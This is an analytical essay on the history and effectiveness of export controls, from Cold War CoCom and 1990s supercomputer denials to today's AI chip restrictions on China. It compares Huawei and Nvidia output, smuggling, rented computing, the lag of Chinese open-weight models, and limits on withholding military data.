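From 1949 to 1994 the United States, Japan and most NATO countries agreed on lists of goods to keep from the Soviet bloc. They met in Paris as the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. It was not based on a treaty, but any member could veto another's sale. According to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a history in the Texas National Security Review, CoCom worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when its list was short. Its members feared the Soviet army and did at most a tenth of their trade with the Warsaw Pact. The first supercomputers, which appeared in the mid-1970s, were also easy to control. *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector* (Johnston 1998) points out that they were large, few existed, and they needed long-term support from the manufacturer.

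CoCom's discipline weakened as East-West relations improved. By the 1970s its members were requesting thousands of exceptions a year, and some ignored the rules. French companies sold the Soviet Union advanced milling machines. When Toshiba of Japan learned of this, it dropped its objections and joined Kongsberg of Norway in selling the Soviets similar equipment. A Leningrad shipyard used it to make quieter propellers, which made Soviet submarines harder for NATO to track. If any of those submarines carried nuclear missiles, this breach made the Soviet second-strike capability more secure.

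By December 1976, the United States had barred exports of computer-making know-how to the Soviet Union, but the White House's Council on International Economic Policy (1976) still worried that Moscow was acquiring the technology covertly. By the early 1980s, the KGB had about a thousand officers collecting foreign technology.

It is unclear how long the controls delayed the Soviet Union. Maurice Mountain, who ran the Pentagon's export-control work, estimated in 1978 that they had contributed to a two-to-five-year American lead in electronics. The Pentagon later calculated from a Soviet defector's documents that the lead in microelectronics had been 10 to 12 years in the mid-1970s and had fallen to four to six years a decade later. The estimates are hard to reconcile, and both came from the department most committed to the controls.

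The Soviet economy would probably have lagged even without the CoCom embargo. Installing new technology put factory managers at risk of missing their quotas. Engineers copied Western plants, but by the time they finished, Western companies were using newer technology. Managers at one chemical works made their British suppliers rewrite an instruction to open a valve so that it specified both hands and three anticlockwise turns. Even so, the historian Philip Hanson thinks the embargo "probably" delayed Soviet military progress.

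### An ally refused

The United States also withheld computers from France. A presidential directive of 1964 opposed American help for any nuclear force that was not committed to NATO. Later that year, Secretary of State Rusk considered two computer sales and wrote, in *Letter From Secretary of State Rusk to the President's Special Assistant*, that the issue was largely whether blocking them would slow the French programme enough to justify interfering in trade. In 1966 France launched Plan Calcul, a state programme to build up its own computer industry. *Plan Calcul* (2022) places the programme within de Gaulle's policy of national independence. France tested a hydrogen bomb in 1968.

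By 1975 French weapons designers wanted a CDC-7600, one of the fastest American computers. In *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff*, Lodal and Sonnenfeldt, who advised Secretary of State Henry Kissinger, supported the sale but wanted France to be free to choose any American supplier. Officials had told IBM not to sell such machines, and the two advisers were certain it would protest if only its competitor could sell them. In the 1976 *Memorandum From Secretary of State Kissinger to President Ford*, Kissinger wrote that a refusal might slow French nuclear forces somewhat but would not stop them. He expected the French to try combining several less advanced American computers they already had. Indian engineers later used the same method with much cheaper parts.

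### India's Cray and the PARAM

In the mid-1980s India wanted a supercomputer from Cray Research, the leading American maker. The United States would not release the Cray XMP-24 but offered the XMP-14, which had one processor instead of two. Announcing this to India's upper house, an Indian minister said the smaller machine met the country's needs (Rajya Sabha, *Purchase of Cray XMP-14 Super Computer from U.S.A*, 1987). The XMP-14 went to the national weather service to help forecast the monsoon.

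India then ordered another Cray, a $10 million machine for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore. Cray built it in about 1990, but American officials spent two years arguing over how to stop Indian scientists from using it to design nuclear weapons and missiles. India gave up on the purchase in December 1992. The following March, *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears* (Auerbach, 1993) described the machine sitting in Cray's Wisconsin factory without its casing, useful only for testing replacement parts.

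By then India had its own supercomputer, the PARAM. According to a paper published by UNIDO, the UN's industrial development agency, the project began in 1987, and delays in getting the first Cray were a major motive. The dispute over the Bangalore machine therefore cannot have started it. The government spent about $10 million, the price of one Cray, and had a working computer within three years. Its designers linked up to 256 small processors that were easy to buy. By 1993 the latest PARAM was 28 times as powerful as the Cray intended for Bangalore, though far behind Cray's best. Such comparisons overstate the performance of linked machines, which reach full speed only on problems that programmers can divide into many parts. But a PARAM could cost as little as $350,000, and universities in Canada, Britain and Germany bought them.

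American exporters said Washington had created a competitor to Cray and gained nothing. Gary Milhollin, whose Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control campaigns for strict controls, took India's PARAM as proof that the policy was right. He said a man's ability to make his own pistol was no reason to sell him an assault rifle. Other supporters of the controls argued that India had built its own machine because it could not buy an equivalent elsewhere, so American companies had not lost the sale to a foreign rival. They also thought the four-year wait had held back India's secret nuclear weapons work.

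Refusing the Bangalore machine probably made less difference to India's weapons research than either side suggested. Any sale would have come with a ban on using the computer for nuclear and missile research, and India seems to have respected such a ban on the weather service's Cray. In 1992 the Times of India complained that engineers designing a combat aircraft and missiles had been turned away from it. Weapons scientists therefore needed other computers whether or not the sale went through. The Bhabha Atomic Research Centre (India's main nuclear laboratory) and a defence research group built their own, according to Down To Earth's *Fray over Cray*, and the United States had no say over how they used them.

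### The 1996 tiers and the trouble with MTOPS

The rules of this period measured a computer in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. Like today's TPP, this measured what the hardware could do in principle and said little about how well it would run a particular program. In 1993 the Clinton administration raised its definition of a supercomputer from 195 MTOPS to 2,000. In January 1996 it sorted countries into four tiers:

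| Tier | Nuclear-armed states | When an exporter needed a licence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Britain, France | Never |
| 2 | None | Above 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel | From 2,000 MTOPS for military or weapons-related buyers; above 7,000 for civilian ones |
| 4 | North Korea | Sales essentially banned |

The exporter had to decide whether a tier 3 buyer was civilian. The government issued 395 licences for high-performance computers in 1995 and 42 in 1997.

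Cheap processors soon made these limits obsolete. In 1997 a 2,000-MTOPS computer was about ten times as fast as the best personal computer. If personal computers doubled in speed every 18 months, a single one would reach 2,000 MTOPS in about 5 years (log₂ 10 × 1.5). A laboratory could reach that speed immediately, at least in theory, by linking ten of the 1997 machines. Buyers could also upgrade a computer after delivery. Johnston cites reports that China had bought computers rated at about 1,900 MTOPS and added circuit boards to raise them well above the limit. The United States raised the tier 3 limit to 190,000 MTOPS in 2002 and stopped using MTOPS in 2006.

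The decision to relax the rules in 1996 relied heavily on a Stanford University study, which concluded that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already impossible to control and that those of 7,000 would be by 1997. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found that the study offered no empirical evidence for this conclusion. The study was also supposed to assess how countries of concern could use the machines for military purposes, but it did not because the government had not collected the data. GAO also found that the administration relaxed the controls without making its own assessment. The Pentagon replied that it had considered the threat in 1995, but GAO disagreed.

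GAO also doubted that foreign suppliers could fill the gap. Apart from American companies, only three Japanese companies competed worldwide, and Japan had similar controls. GAO put India's best domestically built machines at about 2,000 MTOPS and China's at about 2,500, though China claimed 13,000. Russia had apparently never built a machine faster than 2,000 MTOPS.

The Department of Energy, which runs the American nuclear weapons laboratories, finished an assessment of what such computers could do for foreign nuclear programmes in June 1998, two and a half years after the relaxation. It found that the answer depended on the complexity of the weapon and on how much data a country had from nuclear tests. A simulation is only trustworthy if it reproduces the results of real explosions. The U.S. House Select Committee's *High Performance Computers* (1999) gave these estimates of the computing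 power needed, in MTOPS:

| Test data | Simple weapons | Intermediate weapons | Advanced or ageing weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 200–400 | 200–400 | 400–10,000 |
| Some | 400–1,000 | 1,000–4,000 | 4,000–1,000,000 |
| None | 400–4,000 | 4,000–10,000 | Over 1,000,000 |

The committee placed India and Pakistan in the middle of the table, at 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS. The PARAM was already in that range. India had lacked test data, and it obtained some from its nuclear tests in May 1998. By these estimates, refusing India a Cray deprived its nuclear programme of at most a few years of better simulations, which would have been based on little test data.

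### Russia's weapons laboratories

In 1995 and 1996 Russia's two main warhead-design laboratories, Chelyabinsk-70 and Arzamas-16, tried to buy American computers. Russia's atomic energy ministry at first said it wanted them for environmental modelling. In September 1996 its minister, Viktor Mikhailov, admitted that the fastest would help "confirm the reliability" of Russia's nuclear weapons. That machine was rated at 35,000 MTOPS, at least ten times as fast as anything in Russia, according to the Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Says “No” to Supercomputers for Russia’s Nuclear Weapon Labs*. The White House blocked the sales that October.

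Chelyabinsk-70 had already found another supplier, the California company Silicon Graphics, which had sent it four computers in September through a Moscow distributor without applying for a licence. The stated purpose was to model water pollution. The Wisconsin Project's *Russia’s Nuclear Labs Get U.S. Supercomputers* reports that the company said it had not known Chelyabinsk was a nuclear site. However, the Commerce Department's guide for exporters listed the laboratory's product line as "development of nuclear weapons".

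Each machine could reach about 4,400 MTOPS with extra processors. According to Johnston, GAO estimated that the four machines together could reach 9,000 MTOPS and possibly 14,000. They could therefore cover the whole range that the House committee thought an experienced nuclear power needed for advanced weapons. The laboratories also got IBM machines. GAO counted 17 computers sent illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. In July 1998, an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to export violations and was fined the maximum of $8.5 million.

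The refusal therefore delayed Russia very little. It may not have hurt the quality of Russia's weapons much either, since the Department of Energy thought Russia's long testing experience made the computers less important to it than to China. Their main value was to give Russia more confidence that its existing warheads would work.

The United States learned of the Silicon Graphics sale because Mikhailov boasted about it to the press in early 1997. Milhollin told Congress that the government would probably never have found out otherwise. Successful evasion that stays secret is missing from the record, so the known cases probably make denial look more effective than it was.

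### China under the relaxed rules

China made the most of the 1996 rules. The House committee calculated that it might have received 603 American computers of 2,000 MTOPS or more:

- 23 exported without a licence in 1996
- 123 exported without a licence in 1997
- 434 due for export without a licence in the first nine months of 1998
- 23 exported under licence between 1994 and 1998

The total is an upper limit, because most of it consists of planned exports. About 77 per cent of the machines were below 4,000 MTOPS. The committee judged that China had been using high-performance computers for nuclear weapons work, but acknowledged that it had limited information about their military uses. China refused American inspections until June 1998, and inspectors could then confirm a computer's location but not how it was being used.

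China had more to gain from these machines than any other nuclear-armed state. It had conducted far fewer tests than the United States or Russia, had just agreed to stop testing, and was developing smaller warheads. But a full three-dimensional simulation of a nuclear explosion needed at least a million MTOPS, about a hundred times the speed of the best computers the United States had licensed for China. The imported machines could run cruder two-dimensional models, which might help China make modest changes to designs it had already tested. The committee could not say how much the machines helped.

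Congress tightened the rules in November 1997. Exporters had to give the government ten days' notice before selling a computer faster than 2,000 MTOPS to any tier 3 country, and the sale needed a licence if any of five agencies objected.

### Tianhe-2 and the listings of 2015 and 2021

The House committee wrote in 1999 that China had no real supercomputer industry. By 2013 China had the world's fastest supercomputer, Tianhe-2, though it ran on Intel processors. The PLA's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) built it and planned to roughly double its speed in 2015 with newer Intel chips.

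The US government refused Intel a licence. In February 2015 the Commerce Department added NUDT and three national supercomputing centres to the Entity List. It said they were believed to have used Tianhe-2 and an earlier machine in "nuclear explosive activities", but did not publish its evidence.

NUDT designed a replacement for the Intel accelerator chips and had the upgraded machine running by 2018, about three years late. China as a whole lost less time, because in June 2016 another Chinese group took first place in the world rankings with Sunway TaihuLight, which was nearly three times as fast as the original Tianhe-2 and used only Chinese-designed processors. That group had been developing its own processors since before the ban, so its success was not entirely a result of the ban.

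*Hard Then, Harder Now* reports that NUDT continued to obtain Intel's Xeon processors for its supercomputers after the listing, and quotes Gregory Allen's judgement that the ban was "completely ineffective" against sales through shell companies. Some Intel and Nvidia chips of the kinds used by China's nuclear weapons laboratory were for sale on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site.

In April 2021 the Commerce Department listed seven more Chinese supercomputing organisations. It said they were building machines for China's military, and that supercomputers were vital to developing nuclear and hypersonic weapons. Hypersonic weapons manoeuvre at more than five times the speed of sound, and designing them takes a great deal of airflow simulation. Four of the seven were national supercomputing centres and three designed processors. One of the designers, Phytium, had its chips made in Taiwan by TSMC,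 the world's leading contract chipmaker. The listing threatened Phytium's access to that factory, which is much harder to replace than an Intel processor.

The 2021 listing did not stop China from using supercomputers it had already built. That November, a Chinese team won the Gordon Bell Prize, the main award in supercomputing, for work on a new Sunway machine. Chinese centres had largely stopped submitting their best computers to the world rankings, so outsiders now know less about China's supercomputers.

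### Did denial make these states feel less safe?

There is no clear evidence that any of these governments built more warheads or put its forces on higher alert because it could not buy a computer. India responded with resentment and a push for self-reliance. A Cray executive told Auerbach that India was angry about having to give up control over how it used the machine. India tested nuclear weapons five years later, but its rivalries with Pakistan and China had long given it reasons to do so.

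Supercomputers mainly affected whether a state's warheads would work. They had much less bearing on whether its forces would survive an attack, and it is fear of losing those forces that might lead a government to fire early or strike first. A state that doubts its warheads can test them instead. The United States refused Russia's laboratories supercomputers a month after both countries had signed the nuclear test ban, while US laboratories were investing heavily in simulation to replace testing. Russian officials argued that they needed the computers for the same reason. If Russia had been unable to get them elsewhere, the refusal might have given it a reason to resume testing.

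The supercomputer cases are therefore a poor guide to how a state would react if it thought its rival's AI could find its submarines or mobile missiles, but better evidence of how quickly states find substitutes.

### Why AI chips are harder to replace

India could build the PARAM because the United States restricted exports of finished supercomputers, while the processors inside them were on general sale. Today the processors themselves are restricted. A few companies design the best AI chips, TSMC makes most of them, and it depends on lithography machines that only ASML can supply. A state that wants its own supply of chips has to reproduce much of that chain. China is trying to do so without ASML's best machines. *Hard Then, Harder Now* reports that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC has made fairly advanced chips on older lithography equipment, but that a much smaller share of its chips work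 than of TSMC's.

The quantities are also far larger now. The four computers that Silicon Graphics shipped to Chelyabinsk-70 had 24 processors in total. A leading AI model may need 100,000 chips, which would fill 12,500 eight-chip servers. A single dealer could not disguise an order of that size as pollution research, although many small shipments could add up to a useful cluster.

Linking weaker machines still works, but it takes more of them. *Hard Then, Harder Now* quotes one expert who estimated that a Chinese company might need at least 3,000 of Nvidia's slower H800s to do the work of 1,000 H100s. A government that considers the work vital may be willing to pay for the extra chips and electricity.

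It is now much harder to deny states the computing power for the weapons simulations that worried Washington in the 1990s. One H100 performs about 34 trillion operations a second on the 64-bit numbers that such simulations use. That is roughly 34 million MTOPS, or 34 times what the House committee thought a full three-dimensional simulation required. A state that smuggled in one server would have more computing power than its warhead designers could have hoped for in 1999, though it would still lack test data.

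The coalition behind the controls is weaker than CoCom was. China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and its companies are much better than Soviet companies were at using the technology they acquire. Suppliers also have no committee in which to agree on a common list and apply it at the same time. The United States announced its restrictions on chip-making equipment before the Netherlands and Japan had theirs ready, and Chinese companies used the interval to stockpile machines they can run for years.

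## How wide the gap in computing power and models is, and whether it lasts

China is far behind the United States in making AI chips, less far behind in the number it has installed, and only a few months behind in the models that anyone can buy or download. Huawei, its leading AI chip designer, will produce about 1 or 2 per cent as much computing power in 2026 as American designers. But the best Chinese open-weight model in December 2026 matched an American model released three months earlier. Either figure alone gives a misleading picture of what export controls have achieved.

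### What China can make

Estimates of Huawei's output differ, but all put it far below American output. Bresnick cites reports that Huawei will make 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026, which would provide less than 1 per cent of the computing capacity that its American competitors will produce. Feith cites the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, which measures output in equivalents of Nvidia's B300 chip. It estimates that American companies will produce the equivalent of 6.89 million B300s in 2026 and Huawei between 62,000 and 160,000, or 0.9 to 2.3 per cent as many. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* generously assumes that Huawei will make two million chips in 2026, but still puts their total computing power at only 4 per cent of Nvidia's.

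Huawei can grow quickly and still fall further behind Nvidia. The same analysis assumes that Huawei will double its output to four million chips in 2027, but projects that its share will fall to 2 per cent. For that to happen, Nvidia's output of computing power would have to at least quadruple in a year.

Lithography is one limit on Chinese chipmaking. SMIC, which makes Huawei's processors, lacks ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, so it has to print each fine pattern in several passes. The Council on Foreign Relations describes SMIC as stuck at the 7-nanometre generation, which TSMC began mass-producing in 2018. Harithas, writing for CSIS, mentions reports that Huawei was testing its own extreme ultraviolet prototype and hoped to manufacture in volume by 2027.

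Memory is an even tighter limit, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. It estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, if Huawei relies on Chinese suppliers. Nvidia also gets nearly three times as much computing power from each gigabyte. By 2028 Chinese memory makers should have narrowed the first ratio to 11, but Nvidia's better processors should have widened the second to 9. Multiplying the two gives the gap in total output:

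- 2026: 73 × 3 ≈ 219, so Huawei produces about 0.5 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia
- 2028: 11 × 9 = 99, so Huawei produces about 1 per cent as much

Smuggling memory would help Huawei, but even if it obtained ten times its entire domestic supply of memory this way in 2028, its output would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

Huawei's own plans look more promising. The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia* reports that the company has brought its next chip forward to early 2027 and plans new generations in 2028 and 2029, each with roughly twice the computing power of the one before. That would be faster than Nvidia's past pace. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found that the speed of Nvidia's chips at 16-bit arithmetic doubled every 1.43 years. But Feith, using public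 road maps, thinks the gap between the two companies' best chips could widen from 5–8 times to 17 times by 2027. Road maps also don't show how many chips SMIC can make.

### What China has installed

China's installed computing power depends heavily on chips it has already imported. Harithas projected that by the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI accelerators (the specialised chips that train and run models) and China would have 4.6 million. More than half of China's were Nvidia chips adapted to comply with American rules.

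On those figures the United States has 76 per cent of the two countries' combined total. Its share of computing power is larger because its chips are faster. If the average American-owned chip were twice as powerful as the average Chinese-owned one, that share would be 86 per cent. The projection leaves out smuggled chips and Chinese use of foreign data centres, both of which would narrow the gap. On the other hand, it assumes that 1.9 million H20 and B20 chips would reach China in 2024 and 2025, and Washington halted H20 sales for part of that time.

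The United States and China together control about 90 per cent of the computing power used for frontier systems, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). The other seven nuclear-armed states share the remaining tenth with the rest of the world.

More recent figures cover sales but not totals. In the first half of 2026, Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips in China, 44 per cent fewer than a year earlier, while Huawei shipped 572,000, up from just over 300,000. These figures come from the market research firm IDC, as reported in *Nvidias China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* (Baptista and Pan, 2026). IDC counts weak and strong chips alike, so Huawei's 28 per cent of shipments overstates its share of new computing power.

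American licensing decisions could change China's total computing power faster than Huawei can. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the January 2026 rule on H200-class chips cut the performance gap between the best controlled chip and the best one available to China from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. By the American measure of chip power, about 3.4 H200s equal one B300. A million H200s would give China the equivalent of some 294,000 B300s, roughly two to five times what the Institute for Progress expects Huawei to make in 2026. Few H200s have arrived so far. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*, a Russian report on Huawei's leadership, reports that Nvidia's first small deliveries made up less than 1 per cent of its data-centre revenue for the quarter.

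### Smuggled and rented chips

Estimates of smuggling are very rough. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. If smugglers brought in that many B300s in 2026, the chips would supply almost as much computing power as Huawei would under the Institute for Progress's highest estimate. IDC does not say whether its figure for Nvidia includes smuggled chips.

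Rented computing power is even harder to count, because the chips never enter China. Bresnick writes that ByteDance and Alibaba, two of China's largest technology companies, train their language models on advanced American chips in third countries. This was generally lawful until November 2026.

Outsiders can find it hard to tell renting from smuggling, as the Megaspeed case shows. In October 2025 The New York Times reported that the Commerce Department was investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia's chips, had helped Chinese companies get around the controls. Megaspeed could legally rent the chips to Chinese customers but not send them to China. Nvidia said at the time that it had found no reason to believe anyone had diverted them.

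Huang told a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that he now believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips, according to PBS News. He may have said little about how much was smuggled. Zvi's newsletter *AI #197* relays reports that he mostly said he did not know or recall.

### How far behind the models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the time since a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same score on a common index. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the model's parameters on 4 November. It grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model, so a lag measured just after a release looks unusually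 small.

Others have measured the lag differently. Epoch AI uses its own index of model capability, and its *Open-weight models* includes a separate comparison of cyber skills. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, compares the length of the tasks that models can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Two government bodies, the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), also run tests. Each CAISI lag in the table is the time between the June 2026 launch of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and the earlier release of the American model that CAISI found most similar to it.

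| Source | Skill | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Overall | December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Overall | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla | Length of task | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| CAISI | Overall | June 2026 | About 6 months |
| CAISI | Cyber | June 2026 | About 4 months |
| UK AISI | Cyber | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Cyber | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

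Epoch AI finds a longer lag in cyber skills than overall, but CAISI found the reverse for GLM-5.2. It is also unclear whether the lag is growing or shrinking. Epoch AI's estimate of the overall lag rose slightly from about three months in October 2025 to its 2026 level, whereas UK AISI's estimate of the cyber lag has fallen since 2025, when it was between six and ten months.

The measured gap depends heavily on the choice of test. Artificial Analysis (2026), a benchmarking firm, revised its index in October so that 60 per cent of it came from tests with private questions or answers, which developers cannot train on. The gap between the best open-weight model and the leader grew from 3 points to 12. Kimi K3.1 Pro still came first on one coding test, but scored 34 per cent on a set of scientific research tasks, against 63 per cent for the best American model. Chinese developers may have tuned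 their models to the public tests. The new tests may also include more of what those models are bad at.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) is the closest official look at a Chinese model's offensive cyber skills. Testers gave Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser and asked it to write attacks exploiting them. It scored 32 per cent, ahead of GLM-5.2 at 24 per cent. But it never achieved the most serious result, the ability to run any code on the target machine, which the most capable models achieved on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

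The testers also tried Kimi K3 on a simulated company network, where a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and the two strongest American models did so in six and seven. The network had no active defenders, which made the task easier than a real attack. The American models ran without their usual safeguards, so their results reflect what their developers or a government might use rather than what ordinary customers get. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

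A model that is months behind can still be dangerous when defenders are slow. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases before users received the updates, at a cost of about $1,000 each.

### Why the model gap is so much smaller

If the computing power needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, a four-month lag implies the follower has about 70 per cent of the leader's computing power (1 ÷ 3^(1/3) ≈ 0.69). No estimate of chip production or installed chips puts China anywhere near that, so other things must be helping its leading laboratories.

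Chinese developers may be better equipped than national chip totals suggest, because a country can concentrate its chips and these developers also use smuggled and rented ones.

Chinese developers also use their chips efficiently. A model processes text through a stack of layers, and Moonshot found a way for later layers to draw selectively on groups of earlier ones. *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* reports that a model built this way matched a standard one with 20 per cent less training compute. Five independent savings of that size would cut the compute needed to about a third. But Moonshot published its experiments, so American developers can use the method too. Such savings narrow the gap only while American developers lack them or need them less.

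Z.ai saved computing power on GLM-5.3 by not training a new base model. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the company's statement that it used the same base model as for GLM-5.2 and that every improvement came from post-training. Post-training is the further training that turns a general text predictor into a useful assistant or agent, and it has usually needed much less computing power than building the base model.

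Followers have lower costs too. Once an American company has released a model, its rivals know what is possible and can concentrate on reproducing it. Some Chinese developers have also trained their models on the outputs of American ones (distillation). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could explain why Kimi K3 did so badly at cyber attacks. One possible reason is that the public versions of American models have safeguards that block help with such attacks, so a model trained on their answers would see few good examples.

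Nobody knows how much each of these factors contributes, but some would last longer than others. The November 2026 rule should reduce the supply of rented chips, and American companies can try to stop distillation, but efficient methods are much harder to take away.

### What extra computing power still buys

Countries whose best public models are close in ability can still differ widely in how much they can do with them. Anyone may download Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, but Tom's Hardware reports that running it takes at least eight of Nvidia's newest chips, and 64 or more accelerators in Mozilla's configuration. If each copy needs the computing power of eight B300s, the American chips made in 2026 could run about 860,000 copies at once, and Huawei's between 8,000 and 20,000. One copy can serve many users, but the difference would matter to armed forces or intelligence services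 that wanted huge numbers of agents to search for software flaws or study satellite images.

More computing power also makes the same model perform better. Claude Opus 5.5, the leading American model, scored 35 on Artificial Analysis's index at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest, which cost ten times as much per task. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading Chinese model, scored 46 at full effort. A user who could afford only Claude's lowest setting would therefore do worse than one using Kimi at full effort.

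Repeated attempts can make up for a weaker model in some tasks. If Kimi K3's true chance of completing the simulated network attack is one in ten, and each attempt is independent, it would need 12 attempts to have at least the 70 per cent chance that the best American model had with one (1 − 0.9¹² ≈ 0.72). A country with plenty of chips could run it 12 times. China has weaker models and fewer chips, so it needs more attempts and has less computing power to run them.

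Research also uses a lot of computing power, because developers find improvements such as Moonshot's by training many trial models, most of which they throw away. A shortage of chips for these trials would widen the model lag slowly, over several years.

The measured lag also leaves out models that companies have not released. Raschka notes that private models may have reached the same scores earlier. In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies withheld the methods. Comparisons of public models could not have revealed this lead. Harithas expects China to conceal its breakthroughs too, until it has fully developed them, and thinks the United States might learn of major advances only one or two years later.

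### Whether controls speed up self-reliance

Critics of the controls can point to Huawei's sales, which rose by more than 80 per cent in a year while Nvidia's fell by almost half. ServerNews reports that Chinese officials began pressing companies to buy domestic chips after Washington stopped sales of the H20 in 2025. Companies were already switching by the time Washington agreed to license the better H200. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's leaders, acknowledges in the same report that imported chips are faster but says customers can count on getting Huawei's.

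The switch from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's may be hard to reverse because developers are changing their software. Two years ago most of them depended on CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. Huawei's chip-design unit says this dependence has become less of an obstacle over the past 18 months, and DeepSeek has released tools to help other developers use Huawei's chips. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times. It intends to run models there but still largely depends on Nvidia to train them.

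Xu admits, however, that Huawei cannot make enough chips even for Chinese customers. Extra demand pays for research and new factories but does not relieve this year's shortage of memory and lithography machines. Controls on chips and on chip-making tools therefore work against each other, since the first bring Huawei customers and the second stop it from supplying them. So far the combination seems to have increased China's determination to become self-reliant more than its ability to do so.

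Bresnick thinks Beijing would have taken the same course anyway. It has told data-centre operators to buy more than half their chips from Chinese producers, and chip factories to buy half their tools at home. It has also considered allowing H200s for advanced research while telling laboratories to use Chinese chips to run finished models. Bresnick sees this as a portfolio, in which China uses foreign chips where it needs them most and builds up its own industry everywhere else. But Beijing gave these orders after years of American restrictions, so they do not show what it would have done without those restrictions. The industrial plans it made before the controls are better evidence.

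American policy, then, probably brought forward a change that Beijing already wanted, mainly by persuading reluctant Chinese companies to go along with it. Bresnick thinks tighter controls would now add little to China's efforts. Brookings' *Ball game's over* argues that extending chip controls to more countries, or shutting out Chinese models and memory chips, would mostly isolate American companies from the world market.

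### Figures to watch in 2027 and 2028

Sales of the H200 to China could help show why Chinese companies buy Huawei's chips. If Beijing approved large imports and Chinese companies then cancelled orders with Huawei, that would suggest American controls had been driving them to Huawei. If Beijing kept imports low or raised its 50 per cent quota while the H200 was freely available, that would support Bresnick's view. Huawei's orders and waiting times would be more informative than its sales, since it can currently sell everything it makes.

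The United States restricts some kinds of chip-making tools much more tightly than others, which allows another comparison. If Chinese toolmakers gain ground fastest in the tightly restricted kinds, that would be good evidence that controls speed up self-reliance. Similar progress in tools that Chinese factories can still buy abroad would suggest that Beijing's own policy is the cause.

Huawei's computing output as a share of Nvidia's is the best single measure of whether self-reliance is succeeding, which neither comparison would show. Epoch AI expects that share to stay at around 1 per cent through 2028 if Huawei uses only Chinese memory. A rise to 5 per cent with only Chinese memory would mean that the memory limit had eased much sooner than expected. Volume production on a Chinese extreme ultraviolet machine would be just as important, even if the first chips were poor.

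Changes in how far China's best models lag will show whether any of this holds back Chinese AI. The new rental controls will apply to existing foreign data centres from February 2027, so any effect should begin to appear in models released later that year. If the lag on private tests grew from a few months to more than a year by the end of 2028, the most likely explanation would be a shortage of computing power. If the lag stayed at about four months while Huawei's output remained near 1 per cent of Nvidia's, chip controls would be doing little to keep China's best models behind, though they could still limit how many copies China can run.

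## What can be withheld besides chips: data, models and expertise

Governments can also try to withhold data, finished models and expertise, but all three are harder to control than chips. The most valuable military data are never sold, so trade rules have little effect on who has them. The United States repealed its only general control on model parameters in November 2026, five months after it abruptly barred foreigners from using two American models. Visa and research rules can keep foreign engineers out of American laboratories, but those engineers may then go home and work for a rival.

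### Data from patrols, satellites and wars

Software that recognises submarines by sound has to learn from recordings of submarines. A submarine's pumps, turbines and propeller make a distinctive pattern of noise, which changes with its speed. The sound a hydrophone (an underwater microphone) picks up also depends on depth, temperature and passing ships. A navy therefore needs many recordings of the same vessel in different conditions, and must know which vessel made each sound. It collects these recordings by following foreign submarines and by keeping hydrophones on the seabed for years, as the United States has done since the 1950s. Governments keep the recordings secret, partly because a rival that heard them would learn which noises to silence.

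Satellite and radar images are easier to buy, but a model also needs labels identifying what they show. Analysts must mark which objects really were missile launchers, and they may know this only from intercepted messages or other secret intelligence. A state that has watched a rival's bases for decades has an archive that a newcomer cannot buy. The rival can still make part of that archive obsolete by changing its vehicles or building convincing decoys.

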